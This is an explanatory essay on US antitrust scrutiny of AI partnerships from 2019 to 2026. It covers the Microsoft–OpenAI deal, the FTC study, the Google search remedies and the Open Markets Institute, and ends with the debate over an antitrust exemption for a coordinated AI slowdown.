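When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A change to OpenAI's public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later, so leaving Azure might also have been slow and difficult. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use.

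OpenAI therefore used Microsoft's money to buy computing power from Microsoft. Microsoft sold access to the resulting models through Azure, put them into its search engine and office software, and was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. The two companies also worked together on Microsoft's AI chip.

One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." When Altman returned, Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 as regulators in several countries examined the relationship.

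Microsoft defended such deals in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), saying that partnerships between independent companies were "promoting competition and accelerating innovation." OpenAI could hardly have challenged Google without the enormous supply of computing that Microsoft provided, but the same contract also made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft.

Some of that dependence has since eased without an order from any agency. Four days after the FTC published the report, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced Microsoft's exclusivity with a right of first refusal over new computing capacity. Microsoft gave up that right too when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, but it kept a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

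### What the Republican commissioners thought

Both Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the report but objected to its section on possible effects. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He considered the effects section speculative because the staff had studied only three partnerships, for less than a year, and he advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism."

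Ferguson thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not blunt that challenge by controlling AI developers. But he also warned that hasty regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared his objections and wrote that the report left no doubt about the cloud providers' significant role in AI. She suggested that future research look at whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech in consumer products. This concern differed from Khan's, although Open Markets also worried about the effect of private power on public debate.

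Ferguson became chair three days later. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) treated the two statements as a guide to what the new majority would do, and for that reason found the conclusions about the cloud providers' power particularly notable. The FTC's study ended with the report.

### The other inquiries

The FTC's first major AI inquiry concerned consumer protection. *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (Logan, 2023) reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, filed a complaint about OpenAI in March 2023 and added to it on July 10. News of the FTC's investigation broke three days later. The agency had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether the company had handled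 personal data unfairly or deceptively and whether it had harmed people, including their reputations. A chatbot could damage a person's reputation by, for example, attributing an invented crime to them.

In a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee, critics argued that the FTC's demand rested on legal theories that exceeded the agency's authority and would regulate protected speech. The investigation has not led to any publicly announced charges or settlement. In 2026 the FTC sent new subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The 2023 complaint came from a different group, so the investigation is poor evidence of Open Markets' influence.

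GZERO Media (2024) reported in January that the FTC and the Justice Department both wanted to examine Microsoft's stake in OpenAI on competition grounds and could not agree on which should do it. According to press reports in June 2024, they agreed that the FTC would handle any investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Justice Department any investigation of Nvidia. The agreement did not mean that either agency had found a violation.

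The Justice Department then looked into whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to buy chips from competitors. Press reports that September said the department had formally demanded information, but Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. In November 2024, news outlets reported that the FTC had opened a much wider investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing, security products and AI. Competitors had complained that Microsoft's licensing terms made it expensive to run its software on other companies' clouds. The FTC continued that investigation under Ferguson.

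Neither investigation appears to have reached court. In September 2026, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* described the monopolization trials still ahead of the two agencies and named those against Amazon and Apple.

On May 30, 2024, Kanter's Antitrust Division also held a public workshop with Stanford University on competition in AI, where academics, investors, technologists and people from the creative industries spoke voluntarily. Kanter warned that the need for data and computing power could give dominant companies a substantial advantage, and he argued that creators should receive fair pay for work used in AI. Open Markets had raised both issues in its report six months earlier, but so had many others. The workshop gave the division expert advice and a public record but did not result in any new rules.

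### AI in the Google search case

The government came closest to undoing an AI investment in the Justice Department's 2020 lawsuit against Google, which did not initially involve AI. The suit concerned Google's payments to Apple and others to make Google their default search engine. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, and the parties turned to remedies.

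In November 2024, Kanter's division asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its interests in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic. People were beginning to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google. The government feared that Google could use its stakes in chatbot makers to weaken the most likely challengers to its monopoly.

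The proposal resembled Open Markets' request that enforcers reverse the platforms' AI investments, but the division had its own reason for making it. A judge who has found an illegal monopoly can stop the monopolist from extending it into the next technology. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, the department dropped the demand, explaining that a ban could have unintended consequences in a changing industry. It instead asked that Google give notice before making future AI investments, and it still wanted Google to sell Chrome.

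In September 2025, Mehta refused to order that sale and let Google keep paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He extended the ban to Google's Gemini AI app so that Google could not repeat with chatbots what it had done with search. But he was more cautious about drastic remedies because he saw the new AI companies as a competitive threat to Google.

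Both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State enforcers argued that Google could otherwise still buy new defaults with the profits of its past misconduct, as reported in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google argues that it won by "competition on the merits," which antitrust law never prohibits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

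The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they are disputing how to carry out Mehta's order. Google told the trial court that enforcers wanted measures beyond what he had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

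### Did the agencies act too early?

Critics thought Khan was looking for a problem before anyone had been harmed. The economist Brian Albrecht told GZERO Media that the FTC's study seemed like "we need to do something, and this is something." He accused her of wanting to bring any technology case instead of good ones, citing the failed challenge to Meta's purchase of Within. But he understood that she wanted to act early because she thought previous deals had received too little scrutiny.

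The growth of new companies supports the critics. OpenAI and Anthropic have remained separate companies whose models compete with the cloud providers' own, despite concerns that those providers could come to control them. Anthropic took money from both Amazon and Google, which compete with each other, and this probably gave it more bargaining power than it would have had with a single investor. If enforcers had banned such deals in 2023, the new developers might have lacked the computing power they needed to challenge Google.

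Khan's supporters can answer that the two developers' success does not prove they are independent of the cloud providers. The FTC's staff found that the cloud providers were by far the developers' largest source of money and computing. A startup without such a partner may never grow enough to be counted as a new competitor.

They also cite Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which the FTC allowed in 2012 and did not sue over until 2020. By then the two businesses were integrated, and a judge had to imagine what Instagram would have become on its own. By September 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department had failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360. If breakups are that hard to win, stopping a harmful deal at the start matters more. The losses could also mean that judges found enough competition to make a breakup unnecessary, in which case the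 earlier caution did less damage than Khan believed.

The strength of the objection depends on what the government does. The 6(b) study made the companies spend time and pay legal fees, but it did not change their contracts, and it gave the public facts that two skeptical commissioners thought worth having. A forced sale of Google's stake in Anthropic would have been much harder to justify on the evidence available in 2024, because it could have hurt the company it was meant to free.

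## The anti-monopoly movement under the second Trump administration

The anti-monopoly movement still had hopes in Washington after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His vice president, JD Vance, had praised Khan's work at the FTC while he was a senator, and Vance's former aide Gail Slater took over the Antitrust Division that March. Within a year Slater had lost her job, and Open Markets was looking to California and Brussels for the enforcement it no longer expected from Washington. The institute and Trump's FTC chairman were still on the same side in autumn 2026, when AI developers asked for permission to slow down together.

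### Early common ground

In 2025, Slater and Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, gave speeches arguing that conservatives have their own reasons to distrust concentrated private power. Open Markets welcomed both speeches. Both agencies also continued the big technology cases they had inherited and kept the 2023 Merger Guidelines.

The Open Markets Institute and the administration disagreed on AI from the start. When the White House asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan, the institute responded in March with its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). It rejected the plan's premise, arguing that the administration was confusing innovation with the protection of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. Three of those companies held two-thirds of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia held 90 percent of the market for the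 chips used in AI.

Much of the submission repeated the institute's 2023 program, including its calls to block harmful AI partnerships and regulate cloud computing as a utility. The institute also wanted the government to build public computing capacity for startups and researchers, invest in open-source AI, and require developers to get permission before training on creators' work. Some of its examples seemed chosen for Republican readers. To show that a cloud provider can silence people, it cited Amazon's suspension of Parler, a right-wing social network, after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

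Three days after the date on the submission, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. One was Alvaro Bedoya, who had spoken at the institute's 2023 conference on AI. The White House's Action Plan, published in July, supported open-source models and wider access to computing for researchers, but both ideas had many backers, including technology companies. The plan left out the institute's antitrust proposals and called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden to see whether they unduly burdened AI innovation.

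### Slater's defeat

In January 2025, before Slater's confirmation, the Antitrust Division sued to block Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks. The two companies competed to sell wireless networking equipment to large organizations. In June, shortly before the trial, the Justice Department settled, letting the purchase go ahead if Hewlett Packard Enterprise sold a small networking business and licensed some of Juniper's software. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that senior officials had gone around Slater to make the deal. Weeks later, the department's leaders removed two of her deputies for "insubordination." One of them, Roger Alford, then publicly accused senior officials of letting well-connected lobbyists influence the outcome.

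The department defended the settlement on national security grounds, saying that a stronger American company would be better able to compete with China's Huawei. It had also presented its renewed willingness to settle merger cases as an improvement on Biden's policy. Settling can be sensible, since it wins some concessions and avoids the risk of losing everything at trial. The division's head also answers to the attorney general, who is entitled to overrule her. Neither point addresses Alford's complaint, which was about who had persuaded the department's leaders and how.

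Slater left on February 12, 2026. In her last weeks, she was involved in a dispute over the ticketing company Live Nation, which was due to face a monopolization trial the following month and was negotiating with department officials outside her division. Attorney General Pam Bondi had overruled her on a personnel decision the week before she left, according to Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026). Vance stayed out of these disputes. The day before Slater announced her departure, a senior official dismissed Semafor's questions about it as "fake news." Slater wrote that she was leaving "with great sadness and abiding hope," but Common Dreams cited reports that she had to choose between resigning and being fired.

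Anti-monopoly advocates reacted differently to Gail Slater's firing. Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for small businesses, called it very bad for companies that had hoped for faithful enforcement. Matt Stoller, a former Open Markets fellow then at Sarah Miller's old group, the American Economic Liberties Project, wrote that he had "not been a fan of Gail Slater" and that things had already been bad under her. But he thought they could get worse, and he blamed lobbyists for the firing. He wanted Congress to investigate it and to pass a law in 2029 that would automatically undo major mergers completed under Trump.

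The Tunney Act requires a judge to review whether a Justice Department antitrust settlement serves the public interest. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in March 2026 to strengthen that review. In *A Bill to Prevent Corrupt Antitrust Settlements*, an article in the Open Markets Institute's newsletter, Daniel Hanley traced the bill to Trump's direct intervention in several settlements.

### A mixed line on AI

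In January 2026, Ferguson announced that the FTC would examine acqui-hires, in which a large company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Companies must report large mergers to the agencies before completing them, but a nonexclusive license and job offers usually fall outside that rule, so enforcers may hear of a deal only after the startup has lost its founders. Khan's staff had pointed to three such deals in their report on AI partnerships, and Open Markets had complained about the practice in its Action Plan submission. But Ferguson had worried about large companies controlling AI startups since before he became chairman, and there is no sign that he got the idea from the institute.

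The White House was less worried about concentration in AI. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, said it "does not seem to be a problem here right now." He pointed to at least five leading developers whose models overtook one another almost weekly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch had a point about models, but his argument does not apply to the cloud and chip markets, where the institute saw the main danger, because five developers can compete fiercely while depending on the same few suppliers.

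Some Republicans have been closer to the institute's view. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti and Kevin Frazier warned in ProMarket that passive enforcers could let large companies absorb promising AI startups, as happened in social media.

The FTC's most visible AI investigation concerned consumer protection. In October 2026, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The investigation could change how the companies handle safety and data, but it does not address the ownership of chips, clouds or startups. That month, Ferguson also became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that was to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

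The Open Markets Institute objected to some of the FTC's consumer protection work. When the agency proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems, the institute's media center urged it to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the FTC was exceeding its authority in order to undermine state safeguards. Khan's critics had also accused the FTC of overreach when it investigated OpenAI.

### Where Open Markets turned

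By July 2026 the institute had largely given up on federal enforcers. Montoya (2026), in *California Takes Antitrust Leadership Role*, wrote that the administration had "all but suspended" traditional antitrust enforcement. She looked instead to California, where a state senate committee had voted nine to two for the COMPETE Act, a bill to strengthen the state's antitrust law. Her description of federal enforcement is overstated, since the FTC was still preparing for trial against Amazon and the Justice Department was asking an appeals court for tougher remedies against Google. But those cases began before Trump's second term, and Slater's removal gave the institute reason to doubt that new ones would follow.

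Europe also became more important to Open Markets, which has an office in Brussels. In October 2025, it held a two-day conference there on democracy and AI with Article 19, a free-speech group (Lynn, 2025, *OMI's Democracy Conference in Brussels & Google's ad tech remedies trial*). It has since asked the European Commission to support independent cloud infrastructure and to require consent for AI training. It also backed orders meant to open Android phones to AI assistants other than Google's Gemini. *Google's Proprietary AI Chips and a Playbook for Stopping Private Equity* (Open Markets Institute, 2026) stressed rigorous enforcement of two existing EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act.

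The Open Markets Institute's tone also changed. In its March 2025 submission, the institute presented competition as a way to secure American leadership and national security. In a September 2026 newsletter, it discussed how Europe could protect itself from "technological coercion by the Trump administration."

The institute's diagnosis stayed the same. Another newsletter that month cited IBM's decades of control over mainframe computers as a warning about today's cloud and AI companies. In November 2026 the institute published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel for their users. It warned that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. An agent that chooses where its user shops could sit between merchants and their customers, as Khan saw Amazon doing in 2017. A companion report on robotaxis,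 *Right of Way*, called for breaking up Waymo, Google's sister company, and Google Maps. Sherer also warned, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, that the AI boom looked like a speculative bubble, and urged policymakers not to rescue large technology companies if it burst.

Public ownership of AI companies divided people who had worked together under Biden. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump was open to partial government ownership, an idea associated with Senator Bernie Sanders. Elizabeth Wilkins, who had run the FTC's policy planning office under Khan, supported public stakes in major companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argued in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such deals overlooked their civic benefits. The Open Markets Institute called equity stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally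 unworkable" in *Public Equity in AI*, a November 2026 newsletter.

Such stakes are in tension with antitrust. A government that owns part of a dominant company earns more when the company charges monopoly prices, and its enforcers may hesitate to break the company up. Supporters can reply that the public would at least share in profits that otherwise go to private investors, and that courts have been unwilling to order breakups anyway.

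Khan returned to Columbia Law School, and Miller now works at Columbia's Center for Law and the Economy. In February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model, Khan argued in the *New York Times* that the episode showed the danger of protecting American technology giants from competition at home. Her argument applied the position she had taken as chair to a new case and challenged the administration's belief that the country's largest companies were its best defense against China.

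### The request for an antitrust exemption

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier." He wanted AI developers to slow down deliberately, with an antitrust exemption so that they could do it together. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, causing billions of dollars in damage (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

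The safety case for an antitrust exemption depends on how the companies compete. Each developer might prefer a joint pause to a race but still prefer racing to pausing alone, because customers and investors would move to whoever kept going. Each would then slow down only if assured that the others would too. A June 2026 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that one leading company had already said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The article argued that a coordinated pause might be extremely valuable for safety and was also the form of cooperation most exposed to antitrust law.

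OpenAI, by contrast, would not wait for a waiver, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On September 21 the company called for US-led international technical standards (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). By then four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had already agreed to slow AI development. The alleged victims included people who paid for AI subscriptions (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, which may not be enough. The law requires proof of an agreement, and any company may decide by itself to slow down.

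Some members of Congress had been working on a smaller exemption. In July, the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff backed a bill that would let AI developers share information about threats, according to Mills. Senators also tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, as that headline indicates.

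Ferguson had already made the same point at Georgetown University on September 15, when he remarked that if companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at once, "all of my alarm bells go off." He reasoned that regulation makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market, while an exemption would free established companies from competing with one another. He said that he was giving a personal opinion and that Trump would set the policy.

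There is no evidence that Open Markets wrote that argument, although it could have. The institute's main reply to Amodei appeared three weeks after Ferguson spoke. As FTC chair, Khan had taken the same position, telling an audience that there was "no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion" for AI, according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout, a prominent anti-monopolist, objected that the companies were asking for immunity for collusion, a regulator of their own and freedom from state laws while announcing that their products could cause mass destruction.

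Hanley and Arnav Rao, the institute's AI policy lead, called the exemption request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). As the institute's alternative, they proposed that a standards body with members drawn from well beyond the largest companies set safeguards for advanced AI under government supervision. Such a body could, for example, require a model to pass certain tests before release. Developers would still compete to meet the standard, and the incumbents could not privately set the pace of development for everyone.

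The Open Markets Institute objects to exemptions for the powerful. It supports news publishers bargaining collectively with Google, although this is also an agreement among competitors and could need its own legal protection.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason," weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. Joint research on testing methods, or a warning to competitors about a security flaw, would normally fall under the rule of reason and have a good chance of being upheld. An agreement to delay better products is much riskier, since it resembles the classic cartel practice of restricting output.

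Safety is a weaker antitrust defense than it sounds. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

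Many lawyers think AI developers can do plenty of joint safety work without an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller wrote that developers have more room for such work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. They can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress has limited the damages that registered research ventures and standards bodies face. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing principles suffice or companies need clearer guidance.

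Legal uncertainty can still deter cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even clearly beneficial joint testing and information sharing. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed legal protection modeled on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, or new guidance in which agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

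Khan and Kanter bear some responsibility for the lack of guidance. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, their agencies withdrew the government's 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them, partly because the guidelines did not address AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) noted the lack of a replacement when Trump's FTC and Justice Department asked for comments on new guidelines that February. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the agencies to ask whether a collaboration would hurt consumers by restricting output or suppressing innovation, among other things. Under that test, which comes from the consumer welfare standard that Open Markets opposes, a coordinated slowdown also looks suspect.

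Hanley and Rao's argument is therefore strong for testing and shared standards, which need no exemption, but weaker for an immediate pause. A broadly representative body could take longer to agree on its rules than the six months Amodei feared. Their plan also needs a government willing to supervise the companies, but they offered it as an arrangement to last "until real leadership arrives in Washington."
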